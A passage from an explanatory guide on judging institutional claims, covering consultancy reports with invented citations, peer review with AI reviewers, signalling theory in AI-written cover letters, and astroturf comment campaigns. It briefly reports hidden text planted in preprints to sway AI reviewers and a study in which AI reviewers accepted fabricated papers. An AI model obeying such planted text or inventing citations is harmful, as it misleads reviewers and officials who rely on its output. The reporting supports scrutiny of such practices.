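An institution that has done the checking can answer the first two questions in a sentence or so, such as "Our chief pharmacist compared the notice with the full trial report on Tuesday." A description of the institution's usual procedures doesn't answer them, because it doesn't show whether anyone followed those procedures this time.

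### Consultancy reports and a government policy

Deloitte, KPMG and PwC are three of the "big four" accounting and consulting firms. Governments and companies buy their reports partly because the firms' names suggest independence and care. Between 2025 and 2026, journalists, academics and others found serious errors in reports from all three, and in a draft policy from the South African government.

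| Document | What the name stood behind | What was wrong | Who noticed, and when | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | Advice on a shortage of nurses and doctors | Papers that do not exist, some credited to real researchers | A news outlet, after about six months | Admitted for some citations |
| Deloitte, Wellington | Advice on the size of the council's staff | Double counting, old data, overstated pay | Council papers listed errors after nine months | Alleged by the mayor; the firm says it uses AI tools "where appropriate" |
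| Deloitte, Western Australia | Costs and benefits of merging universities | False references, wrong totals | Critics, starting on Reddit, within days of press coverage | Disclosed in the report |
| KPMG | Research on AI in business | Only 5 of 45 citations accurate | A detection company and a news site, after eight months | Alleged |
| PwC Middle East | At least four reports presenting the firm as an authority | False citations and claims | A detection company, up to two years later | Alleged |
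| South Africa | Draft national policy on AI | References to articles that do not exist | A news site, after about two weeks | Minister's "most plausible" explanation |

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page health report in May 2025, having paid nearly $1.6 million for it. That November, a local news outlet, the Independent, found that the report relied on invented papers for conclusions about cost-effectiveness (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). One listed the nursing researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy as an author with six others, only three of whom she had ever worked with. Anyone could have found the error by emailing her or searching for the paper.

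Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of citations. This limited admission is consistent with negligence, and nobody has shown that anyone at the firm knew the papers were false. The report was still on the government's website two days after the Independent published its findings, so it still had the government's endorsement.

KPMG's report most clearly illustrates the question about opening sources. In October 2025, the firm published *Total Experience*, which encouraged companies to use AI agents. In June 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) quoted an analysis of the KPMG report by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text. Its analysis found that five of the 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, 28 altered a real source's title or added false details to it, and 12 were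 too vague or flawed for GPTZero to tell whether any source existed. About half of the cited claims also appeared to be false or credited to the wrong source.

GPTZero profits from concern about AI text, which is a reason to be cautious about its explanation that an AI research tool had probably tried too hard to find examples. Its count of the citations is easier to verify, since anyone can look up the 45 references. The news site The Register found an error that KPMG could have caught by checking its own research. The report said 55% of chief executives in that research ranked AI as a top investment priority, but the research gave the figure as 71%. The mistake weakened KPMG's argument for AI, which is evidence against deliberate exaggeration. KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how the firm had come to publish it.

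The evidence in PwC's case comes more heavily from GPTZero. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*, published in August 2026, describes at least four reports that PwC Middle East issued between 2024 and 2026. GPTZero found references in them to works that did not exist, or that had the wrong authors, dates or web addresses. It did not count some other doubtful references as inventions because they did not meet its standard, so those may be careless errors. PwC told the Financial Times that it expects everyone to follow its quality control processes. In that reply, it did not say who reviewed the reports or whether the reviewer opened any of the references.

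South Africa's draft policy carried more authority than a consultancy's name would have given it, because the cabinet had approved its publication for public comment. In April 2026 the news site News24 found that at least six of its academic references did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft and said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without properly verifying them. No evidence of deception has emerged. Cabinet approval shows that ministers agreed to consult the public on the policy. Few people would expect ministers to look up journal articles, but readers could reasonably assume that an official had done so.

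### Fine print that takes back the headline

Wellington City Council's chief executive, Matt Prosser, commissioned Deloitte in August 2025 to look for savings. According to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025), Deloitte concluded in its NZ$435,000 report that the council had 330 more employees than it should, based on its number of full-time staff per 1,000 households. Cutting those jobs would reduce the workforce by 18.5% and save an average of $33.9 million.

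The council workers' union, the Public Service Association, objected the same day. PSA (2025) said that, according to the report's fine print, readers should validate its assumptions and not rely on them for making decisions. This is the union's paraphrase, and the union opposed the cuts. If the paraphrase is fair, Deloitte committed itself only to the claim that its method gives a figure of 330, which nobody has yet validated, and not to the claim that the council has 330 too many staff. Readers may still treat the figure as settled because it is precise and appears under a well-known name.

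Disclaimers have honest uses, since consultants often work quickly with data that the client supplies and should say so. Prosser seems to have read this disclaimer that way, because he promised to assess everything in the report critically and noted that some recommendations conflicted with what the community wanted. But the number can mislead when people repeat it without the warning. A resident who heard only that the council had 330 surplus staff would not know that the report included a warning that more checking was needed.

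The assumptions did need validating. Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, reports that Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles and used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a campaign group that favours lower public spending. It had also counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked, and treated any role with "project" in its title as a duplicate. According to council papers from August 2026, staff costs were overstated by $21.5 million. The papers described the assumptions behind the figure of 330 as "inherently flawed" and suggested 284 as more accurate, though that figure was not corrected for other possible mistakes.

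Small counting errors can greatly distort a figure like this, because it is the difference between two larger numbers. A council with 100,000 households and 1,500 staff has 15 staff per 1,000 households. If similar councils have 13, the surplus is 200 people. Counting 50 jobs twice raises the staff total by only about 3%, to 1,550, but raises the surplus by 25%, to 250. A reviewer who asked only whether the staff total looked about right would miss this error, which matters a great deal to the people whose jobs are at stake.

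Deloitte stood by its conclusions and said that a human has to sign off any analysis or findings. Readers hope a firm's name on a report means this kind of sign-off, but in Wellington it didn't prevent the double counting. Nobody has shown that anyone meant to mislead, and poor data and haste would explain all of these errors. The mayor, Andrew Little, still valued the report's finding that the council managed its contracts badly, which Prosser had accepted from the start. A reader can therefore accept one finding in a certified report and reject another, depending on the support for each.

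### When an allegation of AI use becomes a fact

On 1 September 2026, Little said in a radio interview that AI had written "large chunks" of the Wellington report. He did not say which parts or how he knew, and his office referred questions to the council papers on the report's errors. Six days later, PSA's *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026) called it "an AI-penned report", without mentioning Little or any doubt. The union's statement presented his unexplained remark as fact, and its readers would have had no reason to question it.

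News coverage can do the same within a few lines. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) states the use of AI as a fact in its headline, while the summary beneath says that KPMG "apparently" used it. The union and the newspaper may not have meant to mislead anyone. Headlines have little room for a qualification, and the union had good reason to be angry about the report.

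As with the ministry's notice, it makes little difference whether a machine was involved. The figure of 330 is unsound and the finding about contracts is useful whether or not Little is right about AI. An editor can report the errors, which the council has documented, and attribute the claim about AI to the mayor.

### "The errors do not affect the findings"

Western Australia's government paid Deloitte A$166,000 to estimate the costs and benefits of merging three universities in Perth. On 12 October, Times Higher Education covered the result under the headline *Western Australia merger ‘could pay for itself 16 times over’* (2026). Four days later, the magazine's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) reported that critics objected to flawed assumptions, "nice round numbers" and reference errors that looked like the work of AI. By 22 October the government had ordered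 Deloitte to redo the report, according to the magazine's *Revise and resubmit* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report*, notes that Deloitte disclosed in the report that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. This counts against any suggestion that the firm was hiding something, but it didn't assure readers that anyone had checked the results. Deloitte called the false references minor errors. The Guardian then found wrong sums in the appendix. For example, the report gave the total of two costs for a merger of Curtin University and the University of Western Australia as A$399 million, when they added up to A$659 million.

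The government said it had been told that the errors did not change the modelling or the findings. Deloitte gave much the same assurance in Canada, and about an earlier report for Australia's federal government that cited non-existent papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Such an assurance can be true if, for example, somebody added the faulty reference after the analysis was complete, or if a wrong total in an appendix is a typing error that was never used in the model.

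But a reader shouldn't accept it without seeing the working. If the benefits of a merger were 16 times a cost of A$399 million, they would be about A$6.4 billion, and correcting the cost to A$659 million would reduce the ratio to just under 10. This is only an illustration, because the figure of 16 may not refer to that merger, but it shows why the institution should explain a missing A$260 million. The institution should identify every conclusion that used the faulty source or sum and show the result without it. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the false papers were cited to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness, so Deloitte needs to cite other evidence for them or withdraw them.

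The two governments also handled their endorsements differently. South Africa's minister withdrew the whole draft, so nobody could keep citing it as current policy. Western Australia asked for a corrected version and, later, a refund. A correction may be enough when the central analysis is sound, but the old version needs a prominent warning until the new one appears.

### A case of suspected falsification

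Carelessness is a less likely explanation in a dispute that reached the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between US federal agencies and their contractors. Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) describes a contractor that sought payment from the Department of Veterans Affairs after a contract ended. During the exchange of documents, the department detected manipulations and redactions in the contractor's financial statements. The board concluded in August that if the department had not detected them, it would unknowingly have had to defend itself against a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million.

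The board's reported words about the manipulations are firm, but the contractor's use of Grok to make them is only a possibility. Whether anyone intended to deceive is a separate question. It is reasonable to suspect deceit, because changes to a financial statement that favour the party submitting it are much harder to attribute to haste than a false reference in a long report. This is still only a suspicion, since somebody could have altered the figures without the submitter's knowledge, and a redaction can have a legitimate purpose.

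People trust a financial statement because of the bookkeeping that seems to have produced it. In the consultancy cases, the institutions had issued the documents themselves, and their checks had failed. An altered statement, by contrast, may show figures that the bookkeeper never approved, so how carefully she works has no bearing on whether they are right. It is safer to get a second copy directly from the accountant or bank that produced the original and compare the two. This works just as well if someone made the changes with ordinary editing software instead of a language model.

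A legal expert told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that the federal government is "fully unprepared" for how bad AI-driven procurement fraud will become. One case can't establish that, and the department caught the changes in this one. But the case does show that officials should not treat a document's convincing appearance as proof of where it came from when the party supplying it has money at stake.

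### What peer review certifies

Peer review covers less than many readers suppose. Typically, two to four specialists read a manuscript and judge whether its methods and argument seem sound. They seldom repeat the experiment or examine the raw data, and few open every reference. GPTZero reported in January 2026 that it had found more than 100 invented citations in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Those papers were around 1% of the ones it scanned, and the organisers noted that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the research. But each paper had been approved by several reviewers, whose approval evidently didn't cover the references.

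Reviewers can also have a model read the paper for them. Nature reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, another seller of detection software, had analysed nearly 76,000 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and classified 21% as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so the estimate is better evidence about the conference as a whole than about any single reviewer. If the estimate is roughly right, about one in five reviews looked to authors and organisers like a specialist's judgment, even though a specialist may not have assessed the paper.

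Another machine-learning conference, ICML, obtained more direct evidence in 2026. It offered reviewers a choice of rules, one of which banned AI from reviewing altogether, and hid markers in the manuscripts that would show up in a review if someone had fed the file to a chatbot. It then rejected 497 papers by authors who had agreed to review without AI and had broken that rule. Some of them may have misunderstood the rule, but a reviewer who accepts a ban on AI and then submits a chatbot's work as her own has misled the organisers about who judged the paper, even if the review is good.

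*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems as reviewers of papers that another AI system had written and that reported no real research. Under some conditions the reviewing systems accepted as many as 82% of these fabricated papers. They often noted concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. An editor who receives such a review should pay more attention to the written concerns than to the score. The test used models from 2025 and no human editor, so the percentage doesn't predict how a journal would perform today.

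Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers directly. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints, from 14 institutions, containing hidden text designed to get a favourable review from an AI system. One co-author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who were using AI against the rules. Whatever the purpose, the text could affect a review only if the reviewer gave the manuscript to a model.

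AI can also make human reviewing better. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a model read thousands of reviews and sent the reviewers private suggestions, for instance where a comment was vague. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. The reviewers decided what to change and remained responsible for the result, so this was more like help with drafting than delegation. An editor can tell whether a reviewer had help or delegated the work, without detection software, by asking her to explain one of her criticisms.

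### Whether checking works

These failures are older than language models. In an experiment published in 2008, the medical journal BMJ tested about 600 of its own reviewers with several papers, each containing nine major errors that researchers had inserted. The reviewers found about three errors per paper on average. Consultants were also miscounting staff long before chatbots existed. Every case in this section is known because somebody caught it, and a defender of the present system could fairly describe that as checking at work.

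The history is a good reason not to blame AI for everything. A list of exposed failures can't show that official reports have become less reliable, because that would require a comparison with earlier years. GPTZero looked for invented references in prominent firms' publications, so its findings are weak evidence of how common such errors are elsewhere.

The argument that discovering errors proves checking works is weaker, because outsiders exposed most of them after publication, even though the endorsement implied that the institution had already checked. A government can also hire staff or cut jobs based on a report in the six or nine months before anyone corrects it. The errors people find are also likely to be the ones that are easy to spot, such as citations of papers that don't exist. A summary that exaggerates a real paper can go unnoticed for years.

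How quickly people find an error probably depends on who has a reason to look. University staff and administrators had vowed to fight the merger, and critics were disputing the Western Australian report's references within days. KPMG's report threatened nobody's job, and its citations stood for eight months. If that pattern holds more widely, an official endorsement needs the closest examination when nobody opposes the claim. The ministry's notice about the drug is one such case, because patients with kidney disease have no reason to suspect that it leaves them out.

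## Weighing style, effort and the number of voices

Readers can see an official endorsement and ask what supports it, but other cues that persuade them are harder to notice. Readers trust a text a little more, without deciding to, when it reads well, when somebody seems to have worked hard on it, or when many people appear to agree with it. The fifth check is to notice these cues and ask how much trust each deserves when text takes almost no effort to produce.

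Suppose the ministry's notice about the invented drug is clear, has a 40-page annex, and draws 300 letters from patients who want their hospitals to buy the drug. Twenty years ago, the pharmacist could have learned something from each of these facts. A clear writer had probably understood the trial, a long annex meant somebody had spent weeks on it, and 300 letters usually meant that many people cared enough to write.

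### Why fluent writing persuades

Writing smoothly about a difficult subject used to require some knowledge of it. People who half understood the subject tended to hesitate, misuse technical terms or be vague, and readers learned to look for these signs. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that this habit of readers fails with language models because people developed it for dealing with other people.

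His argument starts from the theory of epistemic vigilance, which Sperber and colleagues proposed in 2010. It holds that people check a message while they are still interpreting it, looking for signs that the speaker is incompetent, ill-disposed or inconsistent. Because they look for reasons to doubt rather than reasons to trust, they provisionally accept a message that raises no doubts. A human speaker needs knowledge to be fluent, time to attend to somebody's particular problem, and usually some goodwill to be warm. A model's output can be fluent, attentive and warm on any subject, including subjects on which it is wrong.

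Maynard calls such qualities "honest non-signals". The fluency is real, but it doesn't carry the information it would in a person. People already discount some claims, such as an advertiser's claim that its product is the best, because anyone can say so and the advertiser wants their money. But generated text looks as though it took effort, and the chatbot earns no commission, although the company running it may well have something to sell. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, adds that people trust such answers more readily when they appear inside a search engine or email program they already use every day.

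Maynard rightly presents this as a hypothesis. Its weakest point is that people learn much of their vigilance. They learned to distrust advertising during the twentieth century, and could learn to discount fluency too. He also accepts that lowered vigilance can be harmless or even helpful, such as when someone who can't afford a lawyer gets accurate legal information.

Some evidence suggests that models contain information about what makes a writer seem trustworthy. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) gave three small open models 1,400 personal accounts of buying and using products, which readers had already rated for how trustworthy they seemed. The researchers recorded the numbers each model computed internally while processing an account, and trained simple classifiers to predict the readers' rating from them. The best classifier for each model was right 62% to 67% of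 the time. The numbers also reflected whether writers felt fairly treated, certain, and responsible for what had happened, all of which psychologists associate with trust.

An accuracy of 67% is modest, and it slightly overstates the models' performance because it comes from the best of many classifiers. The ratings also record which writers seemed sincere, and some of those writers may have been lying. Yeo and colleagues did not test whether a model uses this information when it writes. If it does, training that rewards pleasing answers could make its text sound more trustworthy without making it more accurate, even if nobody intended it.

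A checker can separate a text's claims from its style by listing each factual claim in plain words on its own line, with the support for it alongside. "This important advance is helping older patients return to the comfort of home sooner" becomes "older patients went home sooner". The trial supports that claim for the group as a whole, with a difference of about 14 hours. If the prose is uniformly confident, the checker can't tell from it which claims are weakest, so it also helps to ask the writer which sentence she is least sure of. Someone who knows the trial can usually name one at once.

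### Guessing whether a machine wrote it

Some readers try to protect themselves by identifying machine-written text and distrusting it, but people did poorly at this in early experiments. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people profiles like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the main experiments, people identified the source correctly only 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy or giving them immediate feedback helped little. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although neither was reliable. They were also slightly more likely to attribute profiles with grammatical errors to a machine, although people had written more of those.

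People have not become better at recognizing AI output since then, though models have improved a great deal. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance, while researchers in six others concluded that they could. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. One of these came from a small study of conversations, in which women who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning.

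AI often only revises a draft that somebody has already written, so the text is partly human and partly generated. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models revise them under four instructions. Then 214 people rated a selection of the posts and guessed which ones AI had altered. They were right in 49% of their guesses, wrong in 38% and undecided in the rest. When in doubt they assumed a human author, so they recognised 67% of the untouched posts but only 43% of the altered ones. On average they trusted both kinds equally. They spotted AI's involvement slightly more often in posts revised with an instruction not to sound like AI than in posts revised with a plain request to "refine".

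One of the four instructions told the model to add an idea that was not in the original post. On a five-point scale, people rated these posts about a quarter of a point higher for both trustworthiness and transparency than posts the model had only refined. Nobody had checked the added ideas. A person who published such a post would be committed to a claim she was not entitled to make, and readers would trust her slightly more for it. The experiment used only six posts and removed the writers' names, so it can't show how much this matters when readers know the writer.

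People also rely on contradictory cues. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared 74 students in Vermont with the English Wikipedia editors who tag articles as AI-generated. The students tended to take a neutral, unemotional tone as a sign of AI, while the editors, who expect neutrality in an encyclopedia, were suspicious of enthusiasm. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often react to writing that doesn't suit its setting, whoever produced it. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the Wikipedia evidence reflects a few people's habits more than its size suggests. A smaller study of fiction readers, *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), found that popular beliefs about AI writing, such as that dashes are a sign of it, led to as many wrong guesses as right ones.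 Some readers called a human translation "flat" and "mechanical" and attributed it to AI.

A few people are good at recognizing AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people who often write with language models could do so very accurately without special training, partly by noticing a lack of originality. An editor might reasonably ask such a colleague whether a model wrote a report. But even a correct answer wouldn't show whether the report's claim is true, because a model may have polished a sound report and a person may have invented a false one without one.

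### When effort separates good from bad

The annex to the ministry's notice reassures the pharmacist because 40 pages look like a lot of work. Economists have a precise account of when such work is informative, which Michael Spence published in 1973. A signal separates good senders from bad ones only if sending it costs the bad ones more. If *b* is the benefit of sending the signal, the condition is:

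cost to a good sender < *b* < cost to a bad sender

Suppose a letter written specially for one job raises a worker's expected earnings by $40. A strong programmer understands the job quickly and spends $20 worth of her time on the letter, while a weak one takes longer to understand the description and would need to spend $60 worth of his. With a language model, the letter costs either of them about $1.

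| | Strong worker | Weak worker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the letter without AI | $20 | $60 |
| Gain from sending it | $20 | −$20 |
| Cost of the letter with AI | $1 | $1 |
| Gain from sending it | $39 | $39 |

Without AI, only the strong worker writes the letter, so an employer who receives one knows the sender is the strong worker. Once AI lets both workers send one, the employer can't use it to tell them apart. The $40 benefit disappears because employers have no reason to reward the letter. High cost alone would not have helped. If the letter had cost each of them $30, both would have put in the effort to write it, and the employer still could not have told which worker was better.

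### Cover letters on a freelance marketplace

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for small jobs with a short proposal and a price. Before language models became common, employers valued proposals tailored to the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers were right to value tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted who would complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful work.

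To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to build a mathematical model of the market, then simulated it without informative proposals. The simulated employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They could no longer recognise ability, since the other information on workers' profiles explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. They therefore relied more on price, which hurt the ablest workers because they tended to ask for more money. Average wages fell by 5%. The simulation assumes that written applications have lost all their value as a signal, and nobody has observed a shift of that size in actual hiring.

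Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what employers on the same site actually did in 2023, using more than 5 million cover letters. That April, Freelancer gave some of its paying members a button that wrote a tailored letter for them. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, then fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and was larger among employers who had hired recently, which is some evidence that people can learn to discount a cue quickly. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most. Total hiring, wages and the share of jobs completed did not measurably change over those months. These measures cover the whole market, so they don't show whether work shifted from stronger workers to weaker ones.

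The platform offered the tool, and using it was no more dishonest than using a spelling checker. But employers could learn less from how well a letter was tailored, even when the worker had written it without the tool. This also hurt the workers who wrote their own letters, because someone who spent an evening on an application in May 2023 looked much like someone who had clicked a button.

Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past jobs on the site. The correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%. A work history is harder to fake than a letter, but relying on it favours established workers over newcomers, who may be just as able. A short paid test would be fairer to newcomers, because doing the task well still takes a weak programmer more effort than a strong one.

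The pharmacist can test the annex in the same way, by asking one of the investigators how they counted patients who moved to another ward, or why they used the median. Anyone who did the work can answer in a minute or two, but somebody who generated the 40 pages would have to do the work first, so a good answer is evidence of effort even when the annex's length is not.

Having a model assess the annex may repeat the old mistake. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how language models separate truthful reviews from deceptive ones. After the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.03). They did not use the most informative single cue, first-person pronouns. An official who has a model sort submissions by credibility could therefore reward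 length, which is now the easiest quality to add.

### Agreement among apparently separate people

The 300 letters to the ministry seem to show that many people want the drug. That was a fair conclusion when somebody had to spend half an hour on each letter, even if a campaign group had suggested the wording. A model can write 300 letters that differ in tone, detail and spelling, so variety no longer shows that separate people wrote them. Like copied reports, letters from one origin add no independent evidence. They can still influence an official who judges public opinion by the number of letters.

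The best-documented dispute concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California. In June 2025 its board considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, and sales targets for electric ones. The agency usually receives only a handful of comments on an item, but more than 20,000 emails opposed this plan. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company.

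It isn't settled whether AI generated the comments or whether they swayed the vote, though the headline claims both. The article itself says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI for these letters, though he confirms that the company offers it to clients. Planning Magazine more cautiously reports a conclusion that an AI platform "may have helped" to produce the comments.

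People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said the platform had made "the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article and had an incentive to claim credit. There was also other pressure for the same outcome. A federal prosecutor had threatened legal action, and Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new equipment.

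Whether the people named on the letters had agreed to them matters more to the agency. Staff contacted 172 of those people, and five replied. Two said they had sent their letters, and three said they knew nothing about them. The agency rightly called the result inconclusive, because nobody knows about the other 167. Staff had other grounds for suspicion. For example, one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, and several messages that appeared to come from different people were sent from a single CiviClick address.

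Putting somebody's name on a letter without her consent deceives the official who reads it. But a person who says she never agreed might have clicked through a form and forgotten, or the campaign might have kept careless records of who agreed. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes a request that state lawmakers made in March 2026 to investigate one such campaign. Deception is a reasonable suspicion in this case, but nobody has established it.

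Officials elsewhere have met similar letters:

- **San Francisco Bay Area.** A software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters against a plan to phase out gas water heaters, as Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports. A business group, the Bay Area Council, paid for them. Chevron gave the group about $150,000 during the same quarter, which shows an interest but doesn't show that Chevron paid for the letters. Takemura notes that ten people named as senders of comments in the region said they had sent nothing.
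- **North Carolina.** Two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, Takemura writes, and learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. CiviClick had helped to produce that campaign too.
- **Ohio.** SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), from the Society of Environmental Journalists, points to reports of officials receiving floods of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

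Whoever used those names without permission misled the officials, but the reports don't establish who that was or whether a model wrote the words.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that more automated campaigns are possible, in which groups of AI agents join online communities, imitate their members and create an appearance of consensus. This is a forecast, and they didn't measure how often it happens. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reserves the word "swarm" for agents that keep their identities over time, share information, adapt to the response they get and pursue a goal with some independence. People running a set of invented personas don't meet that definition, even if AI writes every word. The paper notes that the components of a true swarm already exist, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous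 swarms are in wide use. The American comment campaigns had human organisers and paying clients, so an official can ask who they are and question them.

### What it costs to check

To check a comment properly, someone has to find the named author, contact her and ask whether she wrote it. At ten minutes each, 1,000 comments take about 167 hours to check, or more than four weeks of full-time work. Checking the 20,000 emails in Southern California would have taken one person more than 3,300 hours. A program that produces a comment every five seconds can write 1,000 unattended in about 83 minutes.

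Sampling reduces the imbalance. If 10% of the names are false, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of them is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

so five hours of checking would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. Unfortunately, this assumes that everybody answers. At the rate at which people replied in Southern California, an agency would have to write to more than 1,000 of them to hear from 30, and the 30 might not be typical. It is much easier to ask people to confirm their comments when they submit them, and the Southern California agency is considering a secure portal for that purpose.

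An official can also rely less on the number of letters by sorting them by argument and answering each argument once, however many letters repeat it. "My electrician quoted me $4,000 for new wiring" is worth investigating even if only one person writes it, while a thousand copies of "this will ruin families" add nothing to the first. If she needs to know how many residents oppose a rule, she will learn more from a survey of randomly chosen households than from her inbox, which was never a representative sample even when people wrote every letter themselves.

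For an organised campaign, she can ask who paid, who wrote the text and how each person agreed to send it. An organiser with real supporters should have records of this readily available, while one who made up the supporters would have to forge the records.

### Why polish is no proof of deceit

It would be unjust for officials to discard every letter that looks AI-generated, and it wouldn't work well, even though such text is now easy to produce. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 letters. Of these, 900 come from people who are who they say they are, and 300 of those people used AI to improve their writing. The other 100 letters are from invented people and were written entirely by AI. Even a perfect detector of AI text would flag 400 letters, and 300 of them would come from honest people.

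Those 300 probably include many who find formal writing hard. Ramos discusses personal statements for medical and other training programmes, which readers have often rated more highly when AI wrote them than when humans did. He argues that rhetorical skill should never have counted as evidence of suitability. Applicants who could pay an editor had an advantage long before chatbots, and AI may give some of the same help to poorer applicants and those writing in a second language. On Freelancer.com, too, the tool helped the weaker writers most.

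Real detectors would make the injustice worse. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2023 test of 14 detection programs, which were 96% accurate on text that people wrote in English but 76% accurate on text that people wrote in another language and software then translated. An official who relied on such a program would be most likely to accuse the residents who most needed a translator. Morgenstern and colleagues also argue that people suspect writing that doesn't suit its setting. If so, human suspicion has a similar bias, because newcomers are least likely to know what the setting requires.

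To check letters fairly, the official should ask every writer the same questions about the content, such as "Does this letter express your view?" and "Which parts do you know from your own experience?" The official should allow time and accept answers in writing or through an interpreter, because a quick phone call in English tests how well the writer speaks English. The questions also protect the writer, since a model asked to improve her letter may have added a claim she never made, and she may not have noticed it in a language she reads slowly. If she wrote that her heating bill had doubled, the official can ask to see the two bills.

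## Which channels make exploitation easiest

Applying every check to one claim can take hours, and an editor or official usually has many claims waiting. Which to examine first depends partly on the channel, the route by which a claim reaches its audience. "The drug shortens hospital stays in older patients" could reach the pharmacist through the ministry's notice, a chatbot, a summary above her search results or a text from a colleague. The sentence is equally misleading each time, but she is much more likely to find that out through some of these channels than others.

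### Five criteria

Exploitation is easy when a claim can lose its support without looking any different and few people are likely to notice. It is much harder when the channel has a speaker who must answer for the claim, because readers can question that person instead of having to trace the evidence alone.

Distance from the source is the number of steps between the audience and first-hand evidence, and how hard those steps are to retrace. A judge reading a brief is one step from a published judgment. A person reading a chatbot's answer may be five steps from a nurse's record of a discharge date, with nothing to show what the steps were.

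A channel is easier to exploit when claims take longer to check than to write. An official may need minutes to confirm a public comment that a program wrote in seconds. But if a lawyer spends two days on a brief that her opponent can check in one, the opponent can easily keep up.

Default trust is how much people trust a channel before considering a particular claim. It saves time when the channel deserves it, but it also gives others a reason to exploit the channel. The last criterion, reach, is the number of people who receive the claim, including those who hear it second-hand.

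Some of these criteria multiply one another. If *N* people see a false claim, a share *t* of them would believe it unchecked, and a share *c* check it and discover the error, the number misled is roughly

*N* × *t* × (1 − *c*)

If a claim reaches 100,000 readers, half of whom would believe it and 1% of whom check it, 49,500 are misled. If 10% checked, 45,000 would still be misled. The formula assumes that believers check as often as doubters. They probably check less, which would make the true number slightly higher. The formula also leaves out the stakes, even though misleading one judge can do more harm than misleading thousands of casual readers.

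### Nine channels compared

In the table, M marks an entry based on a measurement and J marks a judgment. The studies behind the table each examined only one or two of the nine channels, with different questions and audiences, so even the measured entries give only a rough ranking.

| Channel | Answerable speaker | Distance from source | Checking against writing | Default trust | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
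| Chatbot answers | A company, but no author (J) | Far, by an unclear route (J) | Hours against seconds (M) | Higher than for a person (M) | Hundreds of millions a week (M) |
| AI search summaries | A company, but no author (J) | Links given, opened in 1% of visits (M) | Minutes against seconds (J) | Probably high (J) | Over 2 billion users (M) |
| AI-assisted personal messages | The sender (J) | Near, if the sender was there (J) | One question to the sender (J) | High between acquaintances (J) | A few people each (J) |
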